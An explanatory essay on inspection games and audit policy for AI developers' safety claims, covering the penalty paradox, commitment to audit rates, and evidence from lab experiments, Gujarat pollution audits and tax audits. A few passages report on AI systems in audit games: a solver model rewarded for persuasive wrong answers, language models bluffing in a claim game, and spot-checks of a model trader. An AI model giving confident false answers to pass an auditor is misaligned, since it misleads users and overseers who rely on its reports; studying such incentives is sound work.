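| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% |

A balanced bettor bluffs at the break-even probability, so p always equals the threshold and comparing the two gives the caller no reason to prefer calling or folding. Against an opponent who bluffs too much or too little, the caller can profit by comparing p with the threshold. In the hand with the king-high flush, for example, the bet was half the pot and the opponent bluffed with three losing cards for every seven winning ones. A balanced bettor would have bluffed with only 2.3 for every seven, so calling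 was profitable.

### The inspection game

The equivalent for audits is an inspection game, in which one party chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to pay for a check. In *Inspection Games* (1995), Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir trace these models to work on arms control in the 1960s.

In the simplest version, a developer chooses whether to lie about safety and an auditor chooses whether to check, neither knowing the other's choice. If the developer lies, it gains G if the auditor accepts the claim and loses D if the auditor checks it. If the developer tells the truth, its payoff is zero whether or not the auditor checks. The audit is perfect, with K = 1 and V = 100 as before. The results below use illustrative values of G = 10 and D = 90.

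| | Auditor checks | Auditor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer lies | Developer −90, auditor +99 | Developer +10, auditor 0 |
| Developer tells the truth | Developer 0, auditor −1 | Developer 0, auditor 0 |

None of the four outcomes is stable. If auditors check everything, developers tell the truth, so auditors can save money by stopping. Lying then becomes profitable, which gives auditors a reason to start again.

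As in poker, the equilibrium is a pair of rates that leaves each side with nothing to gain by changing. The auditor is indifferent between checking and accepting when pV = K, so the share of false claims is

p = K / V

If a is the share of claims that auditors check, the developer is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when (1 − a)G = aD, so

a = G / (G + D)

In the running example, 1% of claims are false and auditors check 10%. The threshold is still K / V, but it is now also a prediction of how often developers will lie. How often auditors should check depends only on what the developer stands to gain and lose.

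Out of 1,000 claims, ten are false. Auditors check 100 claims and catch one false claim on average, so they spend 100 units to save 100. This calculation leaves out deterrence, since many more developers would lie without the programme.

Less accurate audits lead to more lying. An audit that catches 60% of false claims and condemns 5% of true ones has a lower threshold of 3.3%, so 3.3% of claims would be false in equilibrium. With the accuracy Shenoy and colleagues measured at their higher bar, 12.6% of claims would be false.

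The model also changes how auditors should choose between claims. The billing advice, coding agent and biological safeguards in the earlier example had break-even probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.2%. If developers could gain by lying about all three, those would also be the equilibrium shares of false claims, and pV / K would be 1 for each. If an auditor always checked the biological safeguards and never the billing advice, developers would learn that they could lie about billing advice without being caught.

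### Why a bigger penalty may not reduce lying

The developer's penalty, D, does not appear in K / V. Tsebelis concluded that a heavier penalty changes how often the authorities enforce a law but not how often people break it. If D rises from 90 to 190, developers lie less at first. Auditors then find fewer lies and check fewer claims, which makes lying attractive again. The lying rate returns to 1% of claims when auditors are checking 5% of them, half as many as before.

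The next table shows how other changes affect the result for 1,000 claims. The total loss is the cost of the audits plus 100 units for each false claim that auditors miss.

| Change | Audits | False claims | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Developer's penalty rises from 90 to 190 | 50 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Developer's gain from lying rises from 10 to 20 | 182 | 10 | 1,000 |
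| Cost of an audit falls from 1 to 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 500 |

The heavier penalty saves 50 units on audits, but auditors miss more false claims, which causes 50 units of extra harm. Cheaper audits halve the number of lies. On this model, a government that wants to reduce lies should spend money on making audits cheaper before it considers larger fines.

Rasmusen (1992), in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*, gives an example from American football. A captain can pass the ball or run with it, and dislikes passing because the crowd then cheers the receivers. With Rasmusen's numbers, the team passes four times in 15 however jealous the captain is. Only the defence changes, because opponents who know about his jealousy guard less against passes, which makes passing more rewarding and offsets his dislike of it.

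This result assumes that there are enough auditors to reach the equilibrium rate of 10%. If they can check only 5% of claims, a lie gains 10 units 95% of the time and loses 90 the rest, for an average gain of 5. Every developer without scruples would then lie. Raising D above 190 would make lying unprofitable even at that low audit rate, and false claims would fall to 1%. Because auditors are in short supply, the case with too few of them may be closer to reality than the equilibrium is.

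The penalty also has to exceed what the developer gained by lying. Otherwise, even checking every claim would not deter the developer. California's cap of $1 million per violation could easily be less than a leading developer would gain, although a company caught lying would also lose customers and trust.

### Language models in the same game

Researchers have used the same mathematics to train AI systems. In the model that Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, one AI system, the solver, answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. The solver gains something from a persuasive wrong answer, since training often rewards a plausible guess more than an admission of uncertainty. In equilibrium, the share of bad answers is

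(r_audit + r_fp) / (r_catch + r_fp)

Here r_audit is the cost of an audit, r_catch is the reward for catching a bad answer, and r_fp is the extra cost of auditing a good one. If r_fp is zero, the share of bad answers is K / V. In the running example, raising r_fp from zero to 1 unit raises that share from 1% to about 2%. The audit rate is the solver's gain from a bad answer divided by the difference between its rewards for passing and failing an audit. With G = 10 and D = 90, the rate is 10 / 100, or 10% again.

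Agarwal and colleagues point out that training may not bring the two systems to this equilibrium, because they adjust gradually to each other and can keep moving around it. They therefore added a controller that changes the rewards during training to keep the solver honest with few audits. That outcome is best for users but would not last under fixed rewards. In tests on programming problems with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the method reduced hallucinations (confident wrong answers) by up to 52%. A regulator has much less control because it cannot reset a developer's profits from week to week.

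In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), language models play a bluffing game called Strategic Claim. Each of two players receives a secret number from 1 to 6, then claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns points, so players are tempted to exaggerate. A player who challenges a bluff gains 4 points, and one who challenges an honest claim loses 2. If p is the probability that a claim is a bluff, the challenger breaks even when 4p = 2(1 − p), or p = 1/3. This is the same threshold as for calling a pot-sized bet in poker.

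In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. For every two honest claims of 5, there is one bluff from a player with a 1, so a challenger breaks even.

The models did not play this way. Their tendency to bluff ranged from 11% to 73%, and a model's own record predicted its later choices at least as well as any equilibrium the researchers tested. Describing the game differently raised one model's bluffing rate from 8% to about 65% but left another's near 59%. These were mostly older models, and how a chatbot plays a game is weak evidence of how its developer behaves. But the results are a good reason to check the record, where there is one, instead of assuming that p equals the threshold.

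### Objections to the penalty paradox

Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, accepted Tsebelis's criticism of assuming that opponents don't respond to one's choices, but showed that his result about penalties holds only in some games, depending on how the players' payoffs and choices are linked.

A fine that goes to the inspector is one such link. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (Chiarini and Marzano, 2016) uses the example of tax evasion, where the agency collects both the unpaid tax and the fine. Suppose the tax due is 100 units and an audit costs 10. If the fine equals the tax, catching an evader brings in 200, and 5% of taxpayers evade in equilibrium. If the fine is three times the tax, catching an evader brings in 400, and only 2.5% evade. The share of taxpayers audited also falls from 50% to 25%.

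A safety regulator that kept its fines would be in a similar position. With a fine of 100 units on top of the 100 saved by catching a false claim, the equilibrium share of false claims would fall from 1% to 0.5%. This differs from Bova and colleagues' finding that bounties fail because companies in their model could see in advance how good their auditor was. In the inspection game, developers don't know whether an audit is coming, and some still lie. However, a regulator funded by fines would also profit from false alarms, which is a good reason not to fund one this way.

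Heavier penalties can also make enforcement harder. Chiarini and Marzano describe an Italian law of 1982, nicknamed "handcuffs to the dodgers", that made tax evasion a crime. It produced hundreds of thousands of complaints, many about minor or formal breaches, which overwhelmed prosecutors and courts. Because of this overload and repeated amnesties, only a few evaders went to prison. Chiarini and Marzano blame the failure on weak enforcement and still think severe penalties deter when punishment is certain. In the running example, if making a false safety claim a crime raised the cost of investigating and proving each case from 1 unit to 3, the share of false claims would triple to 3%.

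Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, object more broadly that the paradox disappears if the authority moves first, for example by binding itself to an audit rate. They add that even when both sides move at once, the paradox holds only if they choose between a few distinct options and the change in payoffs is small.

The limit on options matters because regulators usually decide how much to audit, and each extra audit may cost more than the last. Suppose the last audit costs 1 unit when a regulator checks 10% of claims, but only half a unit when it checks 5%, because it can then rely on the auditors who are easiest to hire. Raising D to 190 still halves the audit rate to 5%. But because the last audit now costs half as much, it is worth doing even when a claim is half as likely to be false, so the share of false claims falls too, to 0.5%.

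Some newer models of AI audits allow choices of this kind. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which concerns machine unlearning, a company chooses how thoroughly to remove particular data's influence from a trained model, and an auditor chooses how intensively to inspect. Similarly, a developer can exaggerate a safety claim a little or a lot, and an auditor can review it briefly or in depth. Tsebelis's result is therefore a warning that regulators may relax after raising penalties, but it does not establish that penalties are useless.

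### What people do in experiments

Laboratory tests support part of the theory. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, studied 196 people in Leipzig. Half could steal points from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief 5 points. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft, so the theory predicted that people would steal half the time whatever the penalty. It also predicted that raising the penalty from 6 points to 25 would reduce the inspection rate from 83% to 20%.

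Theft and inspections both fell, theft by more. Inspectors cut back, as Tsebelis would expect, but by less than predicted, and theft did not return to its old level. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not fully rational. Rauhut (2009) adds in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that people learned slowly how to play. That paper also reports on 196 participants, probably from the same sessions.

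The prediction about inspectors' incentives was more accurate. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), 200 people played a similar game, and a stronger incentive to inspect reduced theft, as the theory predicts. It also increased inspections, which the theory does not predict. In both experiments, people responded to their own rewards more than the equilibrium predicts. These results weaken the case for making audits cheaper less than they weaken the claim that penalties have no effect.

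A larger and more recent experiment, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach's *Opening the Black Box* (2026), found that heavier penalties can even increase monitoring. It had 675 participants in groups of three. In each group, one person could take 1,500 points meant for the Red Cross, and another, the enforcer, chose how likely a theft was to be detected. Fines ranged from 100 to 1,900 points. Enforcers paid for more detection at higher fines when a person had chosen the fine, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. Higher fines reduced theft in both cases.

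The enforcers earned nothing by catching thieves, so this was not a direct test of the inspection game. They may have taken a deliberately high fine as a sign that the offence mattered. A regulator might react the same way if lawmakers raised penalties for false safety claims. But potential thieves did not, on average, expect more detection when fines were higher. A developer might likewise notice a larger fine without expecting more audits, unless the regulator made the extra audits visible.

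None of these experiments involved companies. A developer with lawyers and economists may calculate its chances better than a student, which would bring its behaviour closer to the equilibrium. But the paradox also depends on auditors checking less when they find little. If a regulator with a fixed budget kept checking 10% of claims after D rose to 190, the developer would lose an average of 10 units per lie, and lying would stop.

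### Mistakes and a handful of developers

The inspection game assumes that every false claim is deliberate. A developer that sincerely believes its claim doesn't compare G with D, and more audits won't immediately make it less likely to be wrong.

If mistakes are common enough, the simple comparison of p with the threshold works again. In the earlier example, a claim has a 3% chance of being a lie and a 7% chance of being a mistake. With a perfect audit and a threshold of 1%, the mistakes alone justify checking every claim. Nobody would then gain by lying, so p would fall from 10% to 7%. That is still well above the threshold, so auditors would have no reason to check fewer claims.

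When mistakes are rarer than the threshold, developers lie just often enough to bring the total share of false claims up to it. If the threshold is 1% and 0.4% of claims are mistaken, another 0.6% will be lies. If developers then check their work more carefully and mistakes fall to 0.1%, auditors find fewer false claims and audit less until lies rise to 0.9%.

For claims about catastrophic risk, the threshold can be as low as one in 16,000. Honest mistakes are almost certainly more common than that, so auditing can be worthwhile even if no developer lies, and the paradox is least relevant to these claims. The number of auditors is the practical limit, and when they can't check every claim, developers may still gain by lying.

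There are also too few leading developers for either side to learn the equilibrium rates from experience. Suppose five companies each make four major safety claims a year. If 1% are false and auditors check 10%, there will be one false claim every five years on average, and auditors will catch one every 50 years. Participants in Leipzig made 30 decisions each and still didn't reach the equilibrium rates.

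A rate of 1% can also be an average across developers who lie at different rates. Rasmusen explains that in a mixed strategy a player seems to choose at random, but need not actually do so as long as opponents cannot predict the choice. In one version of the football example, the defence thinks the captain is equally likely to be jealous or not. A jealous captain never passes, and one who isn't jealous passes eight times in 15, so the defence still expects four passes in 15. Similarly, half of all developers might never lie while the other half lie in about 2% of their claims. A tax inspector with thousands of taxpayers may have to work with the average, but an auditor with five AI companies can give each its own p.

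Those companies also meet the same auditors repeatedly. In *Crime and Punishment* (1990), Bianco argued for a repeated game and Ordeshook for one with more than two players, while Tsebelis defended the original analysis. Repetition can change the result considerably, because a player may behave well today to avoid punishment later.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*. Pairs of people played an employer and an employee for at least 70 rounds. In the single-round equilibrium, employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time. Employers in the experiment inspected 70% of the time, close to the prediction, but employees shirked only 46% of the time. When employers could also pay to punish an employee after an inspection, shirking fell to 29% and inspections to 56%. The simple theory predicted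 no change, because a selfish employer would never pay for such a punishment in a single round.

Nosenzo and colleagues show that, with this power to punish, an employee could work every round without any inspections, because the first lapse would bring a long run of inspections and punishments. A regulator could similarly deter lying by accepting a developer's claims until it caught a lie, then checking everything the company said for years. But employers in the experiment learned after every round whether the employee had shirked, even without inspecting. A regulator that accepts a false safety claim may never find out it was false, so it would have to keep auditing some claims to know when to carry out the threat.

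## Committing to audits in advance instead of waiting for suspicion

Before developers choose what to claim, a regulator can announce how often it will audit and bind itself to that rate by law, contract or public lottery. Game theorists call this commitment. A poker player who announces that they will call every bet has not committed in this sense, because they can still fold and the opponent knows it. Commitment can deter lies at a fraction of the loss that occurs without it, but it obliges the regulator to carry out audits that the break-even rule would reject.

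### What a binding audit rate saves

In the running example, an audit costs 1 unit, catching a false claim saves 100, and a developer gains 10 from an undetected lie and loses 90 from a detected one. Without commitment, 1% of claims are false and auditors check 10% of all claims. The expected loss is 1 unit per claim, nearly all of it from false claims that auditors miss.

Now suppose a law obliges the regulator to check 11% of claims, chosen by lottery. A developer that lies can expect to gain 8.9 units from the 89% chance of getting away with it and lose 9.9 from the 11% chance of getting caught. Lying loses 1 unit on average, so a developer that understands the odds tells the truth. The regulator's loss falls to 0.11 units per claim, all of it spent on audits. Any rate above 10% would work, so the loss can come very close to 0.1.

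Committing to audits in advance hardly changes the number of audits. Out of 1,000 claims, auditors check 100 without commitment and 110 with it. The saving comes from auditors continuing to check after developers stop lying.

The penalty paradox also disappears, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen pointed out. This table repeats the earlier changes to the example and shows the total loss for 1,000 claims, with the committed audit rate set at the lowest level that deters lying.

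| Change | Loss without commitment | Loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 |
| Developer's penalty rises from 90 to 190 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Developer's gain from lying rises from 10 to 20 | 1,000 | 182 |
| Cost of an audit falls from 1 to 0.5 | 500 | 50 |

With a heavier penalty, a regulator that commits to audits in advance can announce an audit rate of 5% instead of 10% and still deter all lying. A government that can hold its auditors to the announced rate therefore has good reason to raise fines.

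A poker player would gain nothing by committing in advance to how often they call, even if the rules allowed it. When an opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 100, a balanced caller calls half the time. If the opponent is bluffing, the caller wins 200 chips half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 100. If the opponent gives up instead of bluffing, the caller wins the pot of 100. The caller therefore does equally well either way, but a regulator has a strong reason to prefer that a developer not lie, because a lie does harm that honesty would have prevented.

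### Why the promise is hard to keep

After a year of committed audits, the regulator has spent 110 units and caught nobody. With p at zero, all 110 audits fail the break-even test. A legislator looking for savings could cite that record and ask what the programme is for. Cancelling it would save 110 units a year, but only until developers noticed, when the loss would return to 1,000.

Catching honest mistakes offsets part of the cost of routine audits. If 0.4% of claims are mistaken, each audit saves 0.4 units on average but costs 1.

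*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) lists reasons why regulators break promises to inspect with a set probability. A court can tell whether an inspector visited, but it can't easily tell whether the probability of a visit was as promised. Politicians may press a regulator to drop a rule that made sense when it was announced but now looks wasteful. Concern for its reputation can lead a regulator to keep its promises if it deals with many firms or with the same firms repeatedly, though Ahmadzadeh notes that this may need further assumptions, such as the absence of large economic shocks.

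### The inspector who moves first

In 1966 Michael Maschler studied an inspector who announces a random schedule and sticks to it. In a later survey of the field, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership and argue that it applies naturally to inspections. The inspected party can't lead in the same way, because it would have to announce that it intended to break the rules.

Maschler's main finding is that the inspector should inspect as often as before, but the inspected party now obeys. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the result to repeated violations with different rewards. The inspector uses a randomising device whose odds the other side can verify, which the paper calls a "roulette wheel". At the lowest inspection rate that deters cheating, the inspected party is indifferent between obeying and cheating. It still obeys in equilibrium, because if it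 cheated, the inspector could raise the rate slightly and make obeying strictly better.

The model also covers what happens when inspections run out. Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two months, and the other side wants to commit one violation. The other side gains 1 unit if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if it is detected. If the inspector uses the inspection in the first month, the other side can cheat undetected in the second. To deter cheating in the first month, the inspector has to inspect then with probability 1 / (2 + b), where b is the penalty divided by the gain. Here b is 1, so the probability is one third.

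Suppose an inspector has one inspection for two months and commits to using it in the first month with probability one third. The other side does not cheat in the first month. Two thirds of the time, the inspection is still available for the second month, so the other side does not cheat then either. One third of the time, it has been used, and the other side cheats safely. The inspector's expected loss is one third of the loss from a successful violation. Without commitment, it is two thirds, if a detected violation does half as much damage to the inspector as a successful one. Commitment cannot remove the loss entirely, because the other side can count the inspections. An auditor with a fixed annual number of audits has the same weakness late in the year. A separate lottery for each claim avoids it. Von Stengel suggests something similar, an agreed overall frequency with a public randomising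 device.

Real inspections also raise false alarms. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, conclude that announced procedures still lead to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions. But errors increase the regulator's loss from committing. The illustrative audit catches 60% of false claims and condemns 5% of true ones. If a wrongly condemned developer loses the same 90 units as a liar, the regulator has to check just over 18% of claims. Each audit of an honest developer loses 2 units on average, because it costs 1 unit and has a 5% chance of losing 20 more (F) by blocking a sound system. The average loss is therefore 0.36 units per claim, against 3.3 without commitment. With the accuracy Shenoy and colleagues measured at their higher bar, the regulator has to check 43% of claims and loses 3.1 units per claim, against 12.6 without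 commitment.

These figures assume that the regulator also acts on every verdict against a developer. If deterrence works and nobody is mistaken, every such verdict is a false alarm, and a regulator that realizes this will want to ignore them. Developers would then have nothing to fear from an audit. The regulator therefore has to commit in advance to acting on the verdicts as well as to carrying out the audits.

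### Costly state verification

Economists reached similar conclusions from a problem in finance. In 1979 Robert Townsend asked how an investor should deal with an entrepreneur who alone knows how much a project has earned, if the investor can pay to find out. Models of this type are called costly state verification. In the best contract, the investor checks only when the entrepreneur reports low income. Douglas Gale and Martin Hellwig found in 1985 that this contract resembles ordinary debt.

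Suppose a borrower owes 50 units. If the borrower pays 50, the lender has no reason to look at the accounts. If the borrower claims to be unable to pay, the lender inspects the accounts and takes whatever is there. A borrower with 80 units gains nothing by making this claim falsely, so only borrowers who really can't pay make it. Every inspection then confirms what the borrower said, so the lender would prefer to skip it. The contract works because the lender has promised to inspect anyway.

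Later work allowed random checks. As Ahmadzadeh recounts, Kim Border and Joel Sobel showed in 1987 that the best contracts can combine infrequent inspections with large rewards for people who are inspected and found truthful. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png reached a related result in 1989 for borrowers who dislike risk. In 1997, Fahad Khalil studied auditing in which the inspector does not commit to an inspection policy in advance.

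Ahmadzadeh's own model concerns a regulator that sets pollution standards for firms whose technology it cannot see. A firm with cleaner technology can meet a stricter standard but would like to pretend its technology is dirtier. If the regulator can commit to everything in advance, the cleanest firms share one standard and face no inspection. Firms in the middle face random inspections, and those that told the truth receive a more lenient standard afterwards as a reward. The dirtiest firms do not operate.

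For AI, the useful case is a regulator that can commit to standards but not to inspections. Ahmadzadeh shows that such a regulator can make its inspections credible by setting a fallback standard so strict that an uninspected firm would rather shut down. If the regulator skipped the inspection, it would lose all the benefit of that firm's production, so it inspects. It gives up the savings from random checks, but no one has to verify that it carries them out as promised. A rule that certain models cannot be released until an auditor has examined them would work the same way, because an agency that neglected its audits would be blocking useful products and developers would complain.

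A regulator that can commit only to inspections never does better than one that can commit only to standards, and it can do worse. To refuse the dirtiest firms credibly, the first regulator has to inspect some inefficient firms that it would otherwise have excluded. These comparisons assume that inspections always reveal the truth, which no existing audit of an AI developer can be relied on to do.

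### When judgement beats a fixed rate

A lottery selects claims for audit without using what the regulator knows about them. Suppose the regulator receives a tip, such as a whistleblower's message or an odd test result, for half of all false claims and 5% of true ones. A regulator without commitment audits a tipped claim only if at least 1% of tipped claims are false. One lie in every 1,000 claims is enough to reach that threshold, because it produces half a tip on average and the 999 true claims produce about 50. Developers therefore lie about once in 1,000 claims, and the loss is 0.1 units per claim, the same as under a committed lottery.

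The next table varies how much more likely a tip is after a false claim than after a true one. We still assume that half of all false claims lead to a tip. All figures are illustrative losses per claim.

| A tip is this many times as likely after a false claim | Judgement without commitment | Committed lottery, ignoring tips | Commitment to check a share of tipped claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tips carry no information) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
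| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

In this example, relying on judgement works better than committing to audits in advance once tips are more than ten times as likely after a false claim as after a true one. A regulator that can commit and also has tips does better than with either approach alone, because it can direct its promised audits at the claims most likely to be false.

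Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, find the same kind of threshold in a model of financial auditing. Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then gave oversight of public-company audits to a new inspectorate, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In their model, peer reviewers are experts who receive a private signal about whether an audit has failed but cannot commit in advance to how hard they will look. The inspectorate receives no such signal but follows a binding plan.

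In the model, an auditor chooses how much effort to put into checking a company's accounts, and a stakeholder representing investors decides how thoroughly to verify a clean report. If the stakeholder waits for a signal, it can verify more thoroughly when failure seems likely, which saves resources and also pushes the auditor to work harder. Committing in advance motivates the auditor by setting the level of verification before the auditor chooses its effort. The stakeholder prefers to wait if, and only if, the signal is informative enough.

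How informative a reviewer's signal must be for judgement to beat commitment depends on how strongly people respond to the threat of an audit. If the model's two incentive parameters are both set to 0.5 for illustration, a committed inspector verifies 29% of clean reports, and a reviewer with a useless signal verifies 24%. This difference is so small that judgement does better even if the signal reveals the truth in only 3% of cases and nothing in the others. Auditors in the model adjust their effort gradually. In the inspection game, by contrast, a small rise in the audit rate past 10% removes every lie, which makes commitment much more valuable. Real developers probably fall between these extremes, with some exaggerating less as audits become more likely and others deciding all at once whether to conceal a problem.

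Gao and colleagues also find that the case for commitment is stronger when verification costs more. A reviewer who suspects a failure may decide not to look if checking is expensive, and the auditor anticipates this. Deep audits of AI developers are expensive, so this counts in favour of binding rules. However, the model compares two pure types, and they acknowledge that real peer reviewers have some power to commit and real inspectors have some private information.

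Leshem and Tabbach (2012) raise a stronger objection in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*. They show that when enforcement can repair the harm, an enforcer can be better off letting the offender move first, because it can then match its response to the violations that have occurred. Whether committing first is better for the enforcer depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Earlier writers had ruled out an offender moving first because they thought nobody could credibly commit to breaking the law. Leshem and Tabbach reply that some offences are visible and cannot be undone.

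The case for waiting is strongest for visible breaches whose harm is reversible, such as missing a legal deadline for publishing a safety framework. Anyone can see that breach, and the regulator can act on it without an audit lottery. The case is weakest for the claims that a break-even calculation is meant to help with, because a false statement about an internal test stays hidden until someone checks it, and stolen model weights cannot be recalled.

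### Will developers believe the announced rate?

Commitment works only if the other side knows about it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games its value vanishes when the follower must give up even a little of its payoff to observe the leader's choice. A developer that is sure the regulator will check 11% of claims has no reason to spend anything on confirming it. The regulator can then check fewer without anyone noticing, and a developer that expects this stops believing the 11% figure. The paper adds that the value of commitment returns when players are less than fully rational, as most regulators and companies are. Publishing the result of each draw is still an easy precaution.

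Developers might also settle on whichever pattern of lying hurts the regulator most. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) designs audits for this worst case, using examples such as benefit claims. In one of its games, an applicant of the low type receives 1 unit for being honest, or 2 for claiming to be the high type, minus a penalty of 4 if audited. If the regulator audits 25% of high claims, the two choices are equally good for the applicant, who in the worst case lies. Any rate above 25% stops the lying, but no such rate is exactly best because one closer to 25% is always better. A regulator should therefore audit somewhat more often than the rate that makes developers indifferent.

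Das and colleagues also compare a fixed policy with an adaptive one, which sets audit rates after seeing the overall pattern of reports. Under their assumptions, adapting brings no advantage, and heavier penalties or cheaper audits never hurt the regulator. One assumption is that the population is so large that no single person can change the pattern. This doesn't hold for five AI companies, because a company that changes its claims noticeably changes the pattern and can take that into account.

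In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested random spot-checks on language models playing a trader and a risk manager. The trader attached a short list of checkable statements to each proposal. The risk manager approved few bad trades even when it checked only a few statements. This is weak evidence that the audits helped, because bad approvals were rare at every audit rate. They may have been rare mainly because the trader had to state its claims in checkable form.

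### Two experiments in Gujarat

The best field evidence on announced checks comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the experiment changed several of the auditor's working arrangements at once.

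The experiment assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants in the comparison group reported paying about 24,000 on average, less than a proper audit of most plants would have cost. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, and everyone knew that figure in advance. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

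Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants covered by the new rules than at other plants, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), and the dirtiest plants reduced it the most.

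Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Random repeat checks look important, because with a flat fee alone, auditors could have kept the extra money and invented the readings. They cite a theoretical proposal by David Rahman to secretly alter what an auditor is measuring and see whether the auditor reports the change. For AI, the equivalent would be a planted flaw. This would also give routine audits something to find, so the regulator could learn more about developers from a long run of clean results, which would be less likely to reflect lazy auditing.

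The other experiment tested more inspections by the regulator itself, and it supports letting officials choose where to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that 481 of 960 plants received at least one inspection a year and a 66% chance of another in each remaining quarter, or about three a year. The added inspections were assigned at random, so officials could not choose where to send them. The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections.

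*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that random inspections raised compliance only slightly and found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials chose themselves. Left alone, officials inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might inspect the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Simulations based on the experiment suggest that an inspection chosen by officials reduces pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the officials had poor information about pollution.

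Random checks can deter if the chance of detection, combined with the penalty, outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. The earlier experiment found that Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a moderate polluter had little to fear from an extra visit. In the running example, doubling the audit rate from 4% to 8% leaves lying profitable because the rate is still below 10%. The two results are consistent if the auditors' reform improved the evidence that led to penalties, while the extra inspections mostly added visits with no consequences.

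### What tax audits do to later behaviour

Tax authorities can track what people pay for years after an audit. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) used randomly selected audits in the United States and found that they raised at least three times as much revenue from the same taxpayers' later payments as from the audits themselves. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) found that random audits in Britain raised the tax people reported for at least five years, but only among those whose returns had contained errors.

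Later improvements of this kind belong in V because they result from catching a false claim. If catching one saved 100 units immediately and another 300 by making the developer more careful, V would be 400 and the break-even probability would fall from 1% to 0.25%. Some audits that look wasteful when only this year's savings are counted would then be worth doing, even without counting deterrence. But the tax studies measure how people change after they are audited. The case for commitment depends on how the possibility of an audit affects people who aren't audited, which is much harder to measure.

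### A handful of developers

The reform of auditing in Gujarat applies to AI better than the rest of this evidence does. The agreement under which AI companies will hire their own auditors resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. A central fund could pay AI auditors, and a second team could repeat a fifth of their tests without warning.

Random assignment would be harder for AI. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can examine a leading AI model, and some of those already work for the companies. Repeat checks would also be less conclusive, because two experts reading the same safety case may honestly disagree, while two engineers sampling the same chimney should get similar readings. Paying auditors to agree with the second team could teach them to guess its opinion.

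With so few audits, developers could not tell from experience whether the regulator was keeping to its promised audit rate or had quietly halved it. In the earlier example of five companies that each make four major claims a year, a rate of 11% means about two audits a year for the whole industry, and each company would go without one in about 63% of years. A tax authority doesn't have this problem, because thousands of taxpayers and their accountants compare notes. When there are so few developers, drawing the audits publicly matters more than the exact rate.

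A single audit rate also has to deter the company with the most to gain from lying. If one release would decide a developer's survival, its gain from a successful lie might be 90 units instead of 10, and the regulator would have to check just over half of its claims. A company close to bankruptcy may not be deterred by any fine. Where a false claim could contribute to a catastrophe, checking every claim is simpler than calculating a deterrent rate. This is feasible because there are few developers, and 20 audits a year is practical, unlike auditing every taxpayer.

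### Routine audits plus suspicion

A regulator can combine a committed rate of random audits with audits triggered by suspicion, and each reduces the need for the other. Suppose careful liars leave so few traces that tips expose only 5% of them. A random audit rate of 6% then raises a liar's chance of detection to 10.7%, which is just enough to deter lying. With random audits alone, the rate would have to be above 10%.

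Suppose also that four of 1,000 claims are honest mistakes, that tips arrive for half of the mistakes and 2% of true claims, and that the audits are perfect. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Routine audits | Audits after a tip |
|---|---|---|
| Number of audits | 60 | 21 |
| False claims caught, on average | 0.24 | 1.9 |
| Cost | 60 | 21 |
| Loss averted by catching false claims | 24 | 188 |
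| Net saving | −36 | 167 |

Auditors use the break-even rule to decide whether to follow up a tip. About 9% of tipped claims are false, well above the 1% threshold, so auditors should check all of them. Among claims that are neither drawn in the lottery nor tipped, about 0.2% are false, which is below the threshold, so auditors should accept them. If tips became less reliable or audits more expensive, the regulator would recalculate and might stop following up some tips.

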